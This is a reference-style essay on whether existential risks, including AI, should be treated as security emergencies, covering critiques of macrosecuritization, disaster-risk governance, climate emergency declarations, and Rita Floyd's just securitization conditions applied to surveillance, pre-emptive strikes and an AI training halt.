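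Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, question Sears's assumption that the logic of security stays the same whatever it protects. They argue that this logic developed historically, as governments from around 1940 replaced ministries of war with institutions of national security and the modern idea of security formed around sovereign states with enemies. Officials trying to secure the planet might apply the habits of national security on a larger scale.

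Hobson and Corry also worry that humanity cannot speak for itself, so somebody has to speak for it. Powerful people have often excluded others from "humanity" or "civilization", and talk of a single threatened species hides how unequally people cause the dangers and suffer from them. The Bikini islanders, whom they do not mention, are a good example. In February 1946 an American naval officer asked the 167 inhabitants of Bikini Atoll to leave so that the United States could test atomic bombs "for the good of mankind and to end all world wars". The islanders expected to return, but fallout made the atoll unsafe, and it still has no permanent population.

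Hobson and Corry also object to treating risks as threats. An urgent response to a threat can end when the threat does, but a risk may depend on countless conditions, such as what students learn in a biology course. A government that responds to each one with security measures may never have a reason to stop. They see Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis as the most dramatic sign of where this leads.

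Finally, Hobson and Corry ask who would decide on the exceptions. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, defined the sovereign as whoever decides when normal law no longer applies. By that definition, whoever could declare an emergency for humanity would have something close to sovereignty over the whole planet. Hobson and Corry see a danger that a "global security elite" working within the existing hierarchy of states would decide on humanity's behalf. Its policies might serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

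The argument about exceptions seems the most persuasive, because it holds even if everyone agrees that extinction would be terrible. People who want to prevent it can still disagree about who should give up weapons, research or land. The appeal to Bostrom is weaker, because his paper came out before Sears's article and discussed policing, whereas Sears wanted states to restrain themselves. Hobson and Corry also leave open whether existential security would bring necessary collective measures or erode normal politics, and they credit Sears with stating openly what others in the field had assumed.

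Sears had some of the same doubts. In a 2020 message that Belfield quotes, Sears asked "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" and admitted to "papering-over difference" in his own work.

Bernstein (2023), another contributor to the same set of responses, wrote of the "antinomies of securitisation" in *Existential security and the governance challenge*. An antinomy is a contradiction between principles that each seem sound. Belfield describes what looks like one, recalling a debate at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk over Sears's paper. Securitization may be necessary to get governments to cooperate at all, but it can also justify illegitimate or counterproductive policies. A safeguard against such policies that weakens the claim to urgency also makes that claim less useful for getting governments to cooperate.

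### Would governments take over the cooperative version?

So far governments have mostly ignored appeals to humanity. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find that none of the many attempts to securitize nuclear weapons or climate change on behalf of humankind has succeeded. They studied the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992. Saying that humanity's time may run out challenges the system of sovereign states, so its officials tend to "eternalize" the danger, treating it as something humanity can live with indefinitely.

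Lewis-Jones concludes that existential security will succeed only if states see it as part of their own national interest. He points to common security, the idea that a nuclear power can be safe only by cooperating with its adversary, which an international commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme set out in 1982. This has sometimes worked. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush took American strategic bombers off alert and announced that he would withdraw most short-range nuclear weapons abroad, and Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar steps within days. They did this without a world authority, though the Cold War was already ending.

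But once states define humanity's interest through their own, they can also use the language of protecting humanity for their own ends. An American president could say that humanity will be safe only if the United States builds superintelligence first, and a Chinese leader could say the same of China. *Progressive and regressive securitisation*, an article on Covid-19 and Russian aggression, uses "regressive" for security politics in which the existential threat comes from "the Other". A government could easily make Sears's framework regressive by naming a particular rival as the threat to humankind.

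An undated draft by Lewis-Jones, *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival*, goes further and provides some evidence for the critics. He wants the securitization of humanity to "overwhelm" nuclear deterrence, possibly through a supranational body that takes charge of thermonuclear weapons. The likely candidate is the UN Security Council, whose five permanent members are the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers. The weapons would therefore pass from those governments to a council where each of them has a veto. He concedes that any harm from action at the global level would also be global.

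The same draft argues well against simply dropping the language of security. Governments have made deterrence so routine that they rarely have to defend it, even though it means preparing every day for a war that could end civilization. If campaigners only ask for calm, officials may keep the missiles and no longer face opposition. Lewis-Jones's most encouraging example, however, is an ordinary treaty. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean, and all 33 states in the region have joined it. They gave up less than a nuclear power would, since none of them had nuclear weapons.

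### Governing risk without an emergency

Desecuritization would leave existential risk to the same kinds of law and planning that deal with floods, fires and epidemics. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, provide a basis for this by borrowing a formula from the study of disasters:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external source of danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is the weakness that lets the hazard do damage, such as badly built houses. Exposure is the contact between the two, such as a city's location in an earthquake zone. Liu and colleagues think the field has concentrated on spectacular hazards and neglected slow collapses, in which a modest shock hits a society that has become fragile.

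Because the formula multiplies its terms, several modest improvements can combine into a large one. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance in a decade that a dangerous pathogen escapes, a 50 percent chance that it then spreads worldwide, and a 20 percent chance that hospitals and food supplies collapse as a result. The total risk is 1 percent. If governments halve each number, the risk falls to 0.125 percent, an eighth of what it was. To do as well by policing escapes alone, they would have to prevent seven out of eight escapes, which might require much more intrusive measures.

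Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how they arise. They supply the examples in the table, and the last column adds possible remedies.

| Source of the weakness | Example | Ordinary remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Human existence | People need food, water and air | Little that law can change |
| Omission | No warning system for supervolcanoes | Public funding for monitoring |
| Negligence | Dependence on a few staple crops | Support for a wider range of crops |
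| Intention | Intelligence agencies keep software flaws secret for later use | A legal duty to disclose the flaws |

None of these remedies is an extraordinary measure, and the last one would reduce secrecy. The UN's disaster-risk office has also taken this approach, using hazard, vulnerability and exposure in a 2023 report to study how crises could become existential, according to *What could go wrong?*, a blog post about lists of possible crises. Cremer and Kemp have criticized the field for straying from such established practice.

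Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some hazards are so powerful that resilience is almost irrelevant, such as an accident in a physics experiment that made this part of space uninhabitable. If Yudkowsky is right about superintelligent AI, it belongs in the same group, because a system that can outmaneuver everyone would also get around their preparations. Secure software and trusted institutions would help a great deal against the hacking, propaganda and unemployment that weaker systems could cause.

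They also warn that an easy technical fix can become a "moral hazard" because officials who lack the will for difficult changes may adopt it as a symbol and do nothing more. Ordinary governance is especially prone to this, since nobody has declared the problem urgent. Ordinary laws can also be dangerous. Liu and colleagues share the worry that surveillance tools meant for bioterrorists could serve a totalitarian regime, and a data-sharing law could provide such tools without any talk of emergency.

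### What declaring a climate emergency has done

Climate change is a useful test because campaigners have used emergency language about it for years. Albert (2022), in *Climate emergency and securitization politics*, reports that 2,252 jurisdictions in 39 countries, including 18 national governments, had declared a climate emergency by August 2022. Martin (2022), in *Climate Change and Global Security*, describes the fear that treating the climate as a security matter will expand executive power and lead to secrecy and the suspension of rights. The declarations have so far had no such result. Albert cites research showing that they mostly led to incremental plans.

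In Britain, a typical case, Parliament declared a climate emergency in May 2019, in a motion with no legal force. By then British emissions had fallen by more than 40 percent since 1990, partly because gas and wind had replaced coal in power generation. Within two months, Parliament raised its legal target for 2050 from an 80 percent cut to net zero. The declaration may have helped, but Parliament made the change through an ordinary order under an existing act, and the Commons debated the order for only about 90 minutes.

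Two real emergencies had much larger effects. During the pandemic in 2020, global emissions fell by 5 to 6 percent, close to the cut needed every year until 2050 to limit warming to 1.5 degrees. They rose by about as much in 2021, once people could travel and work again. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, European governments planned energy rationing and sped up permits for wind and solar power. That December, the European Union's governments used an emergency clause to shorten permit procedures for 18 months without a vote in the European Parliament. Albert points out that European states also reopened coal plants and built gas terminals. Governments acted faster out of fear of a hostile state than they had out of fear of warming, and partly in the wrong direction, as Sears would have predicted.

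Albert discusses three criticisms of emergency language. Audiences may find it calculated and stop listening. It may draw attention away from problems such as poverty, and the geographer Mike Hulme asks why anyone should declare an emergency for the planet "but not for the poor". If it succeeds, governments may override local objections and democratic rules.

Albert nevertheless defends the idea of an emergency, drawing on the political theorist Andreas Kalyvas. Kalyvas uses "politics of the extraordinary" for rare periods when large numbers of citizens organize outside the usual institutions and change the basic rules. On this view, an emergency can widen participation and need not hand power to the executive. Albert's example is Extinction Rebellion, a protest movement that demanded that governments tell the truth about the climate, cut emissions to zero within about a decade, and let citizens'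 assemblies decide how. Its members broke the law by blocking roads and accepted arrest, but they had no power to suspend anyone else's rights.

Mobilization can make an emergency more democratic at the start without ensuring that it stays that way. Albert imagines that such a movement has won office and is partway through a program of carbon rationing that will take decades. Its opponents promise to cancel everything and are about to win the next election. Albert admits that the government might feel pressure to weaken the courts or even the elections, and cites Venezuela, where a popular movement led to strong executive rule. People who live near new mines or wind farms might also find their objections dismissed.

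Albert's favorable scenario also requires severe climate disasters, an energy crisis, and movements able to organize enormous general strikes, all at about the same time. He calls this an unlikely best case. AI campaigners start from a weaker position, since their movement is much smaller and the public has not yet experienced the catastrophe they warn about.

People can describe a threat as existential and still respond to it through ordinary legal means. In 2018 the Pacific Islands Forum called climate change the "single greatest threat" to its peoples. *PLAN E*, published by the US Marine Corps University, suggests that people often use such language to describe what is happening to them, not to securitize it. Vanuatu led a campaign for the UN General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice about states' duties on climate change. In July 2025 the court unanimously answered that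 states have legal obligations to protect the climate, though its opinion is not binding and the sea is still rising.

### Can ordinary politics move fast enough?

The most serious problem with desecuritization is that normal politics is slow, and Covid-19 showed how slow it can be. In *Apocalypse Now?*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2020) counted the shortfalls of international law among the pandemic's first lessons for governing existential risk. The World Health Assembly did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, more than five years after the virus began to spread. Even then, the agreement left the rules on sharing pathogens and vaccines to later negotiations.

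A five-year delay matters a great deal for AI, since companies release much more capable models every few months, but less for crop diversity or volcano monitoring, where the danger in any one year is small. Sears's approach has an advantage here, because only a few governments would need to agree, and they can negotiate faster than nearly two hundred. In a separate paper he counted the United States, China and Russia as the only states able to destroy humanity, judging them by nuclear weapons, climate change and AI. But these three governments would then be making rules for everyone else, which is the hierarchy that Hobson and Corry fear.

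Legislators can save some time in a crisis by writing rules beforehand. But they have to take the danger seriously while it still seems remote, when it is least likely to get attention in ordinary politics.

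## When would extraordinary measures be justified?

Legislators who write emergency rules before a crisis have to decide what would justify using them. Wæver doubted that anyone could give a general answer. Rita Floyd, a political scientist at the University of Birmingham, attempted one, which she calls just securitization theory, in *The Morality of Security* (2019). She observed that scholars of securitization mostly disapprove of emergency measures, but that such measures sometimes seem right, for instance against a highly lethal infectious disease. She wanted a way to tell which ones are acceptable.

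### A theory borrowed from the ethics of war

Floyd adapted her conditions from the just war tradition, in which scholars have argued for centuries about when a ruler may start a war and what soldiers may do in it. She thinks the tradition is the best place to start because war and emergency government can both involve killing and the loss of basic rights. She wants the conditions to make emergencies rarer and less destructive, and she quotes the criminologist Lucia Zedner, who compared security to a fire engine that may run people down on its way to the fire. Floyd allows that no real emergency may ever have met all her conditions.

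Traditional just war theory mainly permits defense against an aggressor, which fits a missile attack but not a flood. Floyd's theory, in *States, last resort and the obligation to securitize* (2019), also covers dangers that nobody intends, including those with no human cause, such as an asteroid, and harms that people cause through ignorance or neglect. An AI company that lost control of a system it knew to be risky would be a case of neglect.

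The Copenhagen School leaves aside whether threats are real, but in Floyd's theory only a real threat can justify breaking the rules, regardless of what an audience has accepted.

### The eleven conditions

*The morality of security* (Floyd, Loader and colleagues, 2022), a symposium on Floyd's book, lists five conditions for starting emergency measures, three for conducting them and three for ending them.

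| Stage | Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Just reason | A real danger is likely enough to destroy something or its essential character |
| Starting | Just referent object | The thing in danger deserves protection because it serves basic human needs; people qualify in their own right |
| Starting | Right intention | Those who act sincerely mean to protect what they say they are protecting |
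| Starting | Proportionality | The expected good exceeds the expected harm, counting only the good of protecting the referent object |
| Starting | Chance of success | The measures are likelier to work than less harmful ones |
| Conducting | Proportionality | The measures suit the danger and aim at nothing else |
| Conducting | Necessity | The measures work, do the least possible harm, and hurt the people they protect less than dropping them would |
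| Conducting | Discrimination | Officials respect a short list of human rights even in an emergency |
| Ending | Timing | Officials stop once the danger is over, or immediately if the measures were unjust |
| Ending | Action | They stop the measures and the alarming language at once, ideally with a public announcement |
| Ending | Long-term aim | They repair the damage so that the emergency does not return |

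According to the chapter on conduct in *The Morality of Security*, the rights that bind even in an emergency include the right to life and freedom from torture and arbitrary detention. A government that meets the five starting conditions is permitted, but not obliged, to act, and it must end the measures once the danger has passed.

Floyd follows Wæver in using "existential" broadly, so a military coup would be an existential threat to Britain as a liberal democracy even if nobody died. She thinks only democracies deserve protection as states, because only they meet the human need for autonomy. If China were about to gain a decisive lead in AI, an American president could therefore appeal to the survival of the United States to justify extraordinary measures, while the Chinese government could act to protect its people but not its own rule. Beijing would be very unlikely to accept this, which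 limits the theory's ability to settle a dispute between the two countries.

Floyd omits the traditional condition that only a legitimate authority may act. *Solar Geoengineering* (Floyd, 2023) applies the theory to plans for cooling the planet by reflecting more sunlight into space. If the starting conditions hold, one country acting alone, an undemocratic government or a private body could be permitted to do this without the consent of the people being rescued. Floyd reasons that any decisive objection those people had would already count under another condition, for example as excessive harm. She would prefer a global agreement, and she admits that her findings make her uneasy.

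Floyd's theory would permit one country to cool the planet if its conditions really held, but the unilateralist's curse gives a reason to doubt that the country has judged them correctly. A theory that lets anyone act therefore also needs a rule about who checks that judgment.

### When does permission become a duty?

In her article on last resort, Floyd compared three ways of deciding when a government must take emergency measures. If officials first have to exhaust every alternative, they will almost never have a duty to act, because they can nearly always try a little longer to persuade the people causing the danger. If emergency measures need only be the best option, the duty arises too easily, because a government would have to suspend rights whenever it gave emergency measures a 51 percent chance of working and ordinary politics 49 percent. She chose a middle position, in which the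 duty begins once officials have tried the plausible alternatives at least once and failed.

This position requires scholars to agree beforehand on which alternatives count for each kind of danger and how long governments should try them. For AI, the alternatives might include company promises, incident reports, licenses and a treaty. People who expect superintelligence within two years would give these much less time than people who expect it in thirty. Floyd acknowledges that waiting can lead to deaths.

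She makes a stronger claim about unintended dangers to humanity's existence, such as a highly contagious disease. In those rare cases, she argues, states fulfill their duties only if they protect citizens by "all available means". Taken literally, that phrase conflicts with her view that some rights bind even in an emergency.

Floyd's *The Duty to Secure* (2024) develops the position into a general account of who must act. Its central idea, as Baciu (2024) explains in a review, is a "must cause", which exists when there is a just cause, a right intention, proportionality and a last resort. In the chapter *States and the Obligation to Securitize*, Floyd (2024) argues that a government then has an overriding duty to the people living in its territory. An unjust government has this duty too, though it may not use emergency measures to defend its own regime. The duty to rescue people in other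 countries is weaker, since the costs and risks to the rescuer can outweigh it.

*The Duty to Secure* argues that if nobody else will protect the people in danger, the duty falls on the UN Security Council. This is a problem for existential risk from AI, because the United States and China lead its development and each can veto the council's decisions. The council might therefore be unable to stop a dangerous project in the countries most likely to run one.

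### Three cases

Floyd has applied the starting conditions to geoengineering in published work. In the symposium by Floyd and colleagues, the philosopher Jessica Wolfendale applied Floyd's theory to Black resistance to white supremacy in the United States. Lewis-Jones draws on it in his undated draft on nuclear deterrence. The verdicts in the next table are this reference's own, as are the formula and worked numbers in the rest of the section.

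| Condition | Worldwide surveillance against an undiscovered technology | Pre-emptive strike on a dangerous project | Treaty-based halt to AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real danger | Not met, because nobody knows whether such a technology is possible | Met only with strong evidence about that project | Disputed |
| Worthy referent object | Met, if it is humanity | Met if it is humanity, not if it is the attacker's lead in a race | Met |
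| Sincere intention | Hard to guarantee over decades | Doubtful if the attacker has a similar project | Doubtful if the leading states exempt themselves |
| Good exceeds harm | Unknown; depends on the risk of tyranny | Depends mainly on the risk of war | Plausible if the danger is at least moderately likely |
| Better chance than milder measures | Not shown | Only if pressure and talks have failed or would take too long | Plausible, since a company that stops alone falls behind |
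| Narrow conduct with the least harm | Not met, because it watches everyone | Possible for one isolated site | Met for limits on large clusters; doubtful for bans on research |
| Core rights | At risk from detention on weak evidence | At risk, because staff and neighbors may die | Mostly safe |
| A way to end | None while invention continues | The strike ends, but the project may restart | A condition for lifting it, but no date |

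Surveillance fails Floyd's requirement of a just reason, since the danger may not exist. Bostrom could reply that waiting until the danger is discovered may leave too little time. Floyd's theory would still let governments prepare by ordinary means, such as laboratory licenses and outbreak monitoring, but it would not let them set up the surveillance before they had identified a threat.

A strike could be justified only if the attacker had good evidence that a particular project was close to causing a catastrophe, had reason to think that nothing milder would stop it in time, and was acting for the reason it gave. That last condition would be hard to verify. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, examined 25 statements by American agencies, technical organizations and news media, and identified two main ways of talking about AI as a security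 issue, one of which centers on concrete adversaries. A government that talks this way may sincerely believe that a rival's project endangers humanity, but outsiders would struggle to tell that belief from a wish to stay ahead.

The halt is the easiest measure to justify, partly because much of it needs no special justification. If legislatures approve a limit on large training runs, that is what Floyd calls politicization, the ordinary alternative to emergency measures. This alternative also weakens the case for a strike, because a strike must have a better chance of success than a treaty, and nobody can say with confidence that it does before governments have seriously tried to negotiate one. The parts of the draft agreement that restrict research or allow attacks on other countries would still have to meet all of Floyd's conditions.

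### Is a threat objective if experts disagree about it?

Floyd requires a danger with a "sufficiently high probability", but she gives no number when she states the condition. For a comet, astronomers can calculate an orbit and roughly agree. For AI, suppose that one competent group puts the chance of a project killing everyone at 10 percent and another puts it at 0.1 percent. The actual danger doesn't depend on either estimate, but officials have only estimates to act on.

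Rataj argues in a 2022 thesis that this uncertainty undermines the whole theory, because the theory's distinction between just and unjust measures depends on identifying "real" threats. She refers to the security dilemma, in which states cannot be sure of one another's capabilities and intentions, so each may read the other's defensive steps as a threat. The problem is worse for AI, since even the developers may not know what their system can do.

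Floyd has a partial answer. In her theory, what officials may do depends on the evidence available to them. If they act on good evidence and turn out to be wrong, they have made a mistake but have not necessarily acted unethically. This covers an honest false alarm, but it does not explain how officials should decide which of two groups of experts to believe.

A practical rule would be to require more certainty for harsher measures. Officials could adopt licenses or inspections based on the higher estimate of the risk, but a strike would have to be justified even on the lowest estimate that well-informed people seriously defend. A company could exploit this rule by paying for a low estimate, so someone independent would have to decide which estimates were serious.

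### Can future people be what the measure protects?

Floyd lists political and social orders, ecosystems, non-human species and individuals as possible referent objects, but not future people. This omission makes little difference for extinction in the near future, because about eight billion living individuals would die and their deaths alone would give a just reason.

Floyd's standard of basic human needs could reasonably extend to future people threatened by a slow danger, such as a process that would ruin farming in two centuries. Somebody will presumably be alive then, and those people will need food, whoever they turn out to be. Extending the standard to people who will exist only if humanity survives is harder, because philosophers disagree about whether anyone is harmed by never being born.

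The choice of referent object also affects the calculation of benefits, because Floyd counts only the good of protecting the declared one. So an official who justifies a strike by the danger to people now alive may not also count the protection of trillions of future lives.

### What the proportionality condition can and cannot restrain

One way to write Floyd's starting condition of proportionality is

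*p* × *r* × *L* > *H*

Here *p* is the probability of the disaster if nobody takes the measure, *r* is the share of that probability the measure removes, *L* is the loss if the disaster happens, and *H* is the expected harm of the measure. The left side is the measure's expected good. Only *L* changes in the table.

| | A severe epidemic | Extinction, counting people now alive | Extinction, counting future people |
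|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 2 percent | 2 percent | 2 percent |
| *r* | 25 percent | 25 percent | 25 percent |
| *L* | 10 million lives | 8 billion lives | 10¹⁶ lives |
| Expected good | 50,000 lives | 40 million lives | 50 trillion lives |

The condition restrains officials in the epidemic case. A quarantine that would cause 20,000 deaths meets it, but one that would cause 100,000 does not. If new evidence lowered the probability of the epidemic from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, the expected number of lives saved would fall to 12,500 and the first quarantine would fail too, so officials have a reason to keep checking the evidence.

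With Bostrom's cautious figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, almost any measure meets the condition, even one that killed seven billion people, as long as the survivors could rebuild. Evidence also stops mattering, because a measure would still pass if the official had overestimated *p* a thousandfold. The condition would even permit killing 9,000 people to reduce a one-in-a-million risk by one millionth, since that reduction would save an expected 10,000 lives (10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁶).

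A defender would say that *H* must include the chance *q* that the measure itself leads to an inescapable tyranny as bad as extinction. The enormous number is then on both sides, so the condition becomes *p* × *r* > *q*. But as with other appeals to the danger of permanent tyranny, the people whom the measure jails or kills along the way still count for almost nothing.

Even with future people left out, as in the middle column, a measure expected to kill 30 million living people still passes. Someone who accepts a 2 percent estimate of the chance of extinction and wants to rule out such measures needs a limit that does not depend on this calculation.

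Floyd sets such limits in her conditions on conduct, which require the least harmful effective measure and respect for core rights. But the just war tradition also contains a famous exception. Michael Walzer, its most influential modern writer, argued that Britain could deliberately bomb German cities while a Nazi victory seemed imminent, because it faced a "supreme emergency". He thought this excuse expired once the danger of defeat had passed, though the bombing continued. Human extinction would be a stronger case for the exception than a Nazi victory, so anyone who wants absolute limits has to reject the exception openly.

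The formula also assumes that all harms can be measured on one scale. Floyd compares a possible rescue of Fiji, Kiribati, the Marshall Islands and the Maldives, which together have about 1.6 million people, with the effect of overcooling on 1.3 billion Indians. She thinks a smaller harm to many people can outweigh a greater harm to a few, but only if the smaller harm is close enough in seriousness to the greater one. On that view, the loss of privacy for eight billion people might count heavily against worldwide surveillance or hardly at all, depending on how serious the loss is for each person.

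### What is a reasonable chance of success?

Wolfendale thought Floyd's test of success would forbid resistance by people too weak to win. Floyd replied in the symposium that a measure needs only a better chance of success than the less harmful options. This allows the weak to resist, but it is also a permissive rule for powerful states. If strikes had a 4 percent chance of stopping a dangerous technology and a treaty had a 3 percent chance, the strikes would pass the test.

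The comparison can also mislead officials who treat the options as separate. A government that bombs a rival's data center probably lowers the chance of a treaty with that rival. Suppose the strikes have a 4 percent chance of success but cut the treaty's chance from 3 percent to 1 percent. If only one of the two could succeed, their combined chance would be 5 percent. That is 2 points more than the treaty alone, half the gain the strikes seemed to offer.

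A minimum chance of success would be stricter. For example, governments might agree never to kill people in a pre-emptive attack that was more likely to fail than to succeed. This is closer to the traditional just war condition, which requires a real prospect of winning. But it would forbid a strike with a 40 percent chance of preventing certain extinction, and hardly anyone would think that right.

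### How does a measure end if the danger never does?

Floyd's condition on timing works well for an epidemic that ends, but it gives little guidance about a technology that could be rediscovered at any time, because officials can truthfully say every year that the danger remains.

The French state of emergency shows how emergency powers can become permanent. France declared it on the night of the Paris attacks in November 2015, and parliament extended it six times. The measures fell more heavily on Arabs and Muslims than on other residents. When the emergency ended in November 2017, a new law had already made versions of several of its powers permanent. Terrorism had not ended, so the government could argue that it still needed them.

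Fiona de Londras, a law professor who contributed to the symposium, points to another obstacle. International counterterrorism now supports so many institutions and budgets that those institutions have reasons to keep it going. An inspectorate for AI chips could develop a similar interest in its own continuation. Floyd suggested that governments might refocus such institutions on another real threat, but doubted that this would be morally justifiable.

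Her condition of necessity offers a better way to end emergency measures, because it applies for as long as they last. The measures must keep doing less harm to the people they protect than dropping them would. If a law made officials prove this to a court or legislature every year, the measures could end while some danger remained. Any lasting danger would then need permanent rules, which a legislature can debate and adopt as ordinary law. For AI, an emergency halt might last a year while legislators decided on permanent limits for training.

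### Does the theory make emergency rule respectable?

Some critics fear that governments seeking emergency powers will use any list of conditions as a script. Politicians have used just war theory this way, and an official could recite Floyd's eleven conditions in a speech about AI without meeting any of them. Floyd concedes that just war theory has been abused, but answers that it also gave the public in liberal democracies a vocabulary for criticizing the 2003 invasion of Iraq. She hopes her theory will likewise help people hold officials to account. The Iraq case gives evidence for both sides, since just war ideas informed the public debate well but the invasion went ahead anyway. Officials also claim necessity without any theory, though, so the realistic alternative to Floyd's conditions is probably emergency measures with no agreed standard for judging them.

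The people who apply the conditions also have a stake in the outcome. A president who wants to bomb a data center would judge whether the threat was real, whether the strike was proportionate and whether the president's own intentions were good. Baciu asks from whose perspective a measure should be just, and doubts that members of the Security Council would agree. Floyd's main safeguard is criticism by journalists and the public, which can do little about a secret operation until it is over. She also raises the possibility of writing some of the conditions into law and having courts enforce them. The hearings in the FRONTIER Act are a modest example of this, though no court could easily review a strike abroad before it happened.

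Ian Loader, a criminologist at Oxford, doubts that officials would use the theory even if they meant well. In a crisis they feel they have no time to weigh evidence about several possible futures, and they often deny that they are doing anything exceptional. Floyd replies that there is often more time than people think. In Britain in March 2020, two weeks passed between Boris Johnson telling people with Covid symptoms to stay at home and the lockdown becoming law. Planners would usually have longer before an attack on a data center, so secrecy is a greater obstacle to using the theory there than haste.

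The political theorist Chris Brown (2025), in *The duty to secure and the Just war*, praises Floyd's originality but thinks her analytical approach to just war theory limits how far her ideas apply. This approach relies heavily on imagined cases, which help isolate a principle but make it easier to overlook who bears the burden of applying it. An imagined state of emergency affects citizens in general, whereas the French state of emergency burdened some citizens more than others.

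Paul Roe, who studies international relations, finds Floyd's theory too narrow. In a wave of burglaries, for example, police can arrest the burglars, homeowners can fit alarms, or the city can open youth centers and help young people find work. Roe argues that the theory judges only harsh measures like arrests, although much security policy consists of the milder ones. Her conditions may also fail to cover a harmful policy that legislators adopt after an ordinary debate. Floyd answers that a harmful law is not an emergency measure unless somebody has justified it by pointing to a threat.

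Floyd accepts that less drastic security measures need ethical rules too. For existential risk, these measures would include chip registers, monitoring of laboratories and checks on researchers, which are far more likely than a strike and may last much longer. She suggested that a theory for them would have to give more weight to fair procedures and to the public's consent, which her own conditions do not require.
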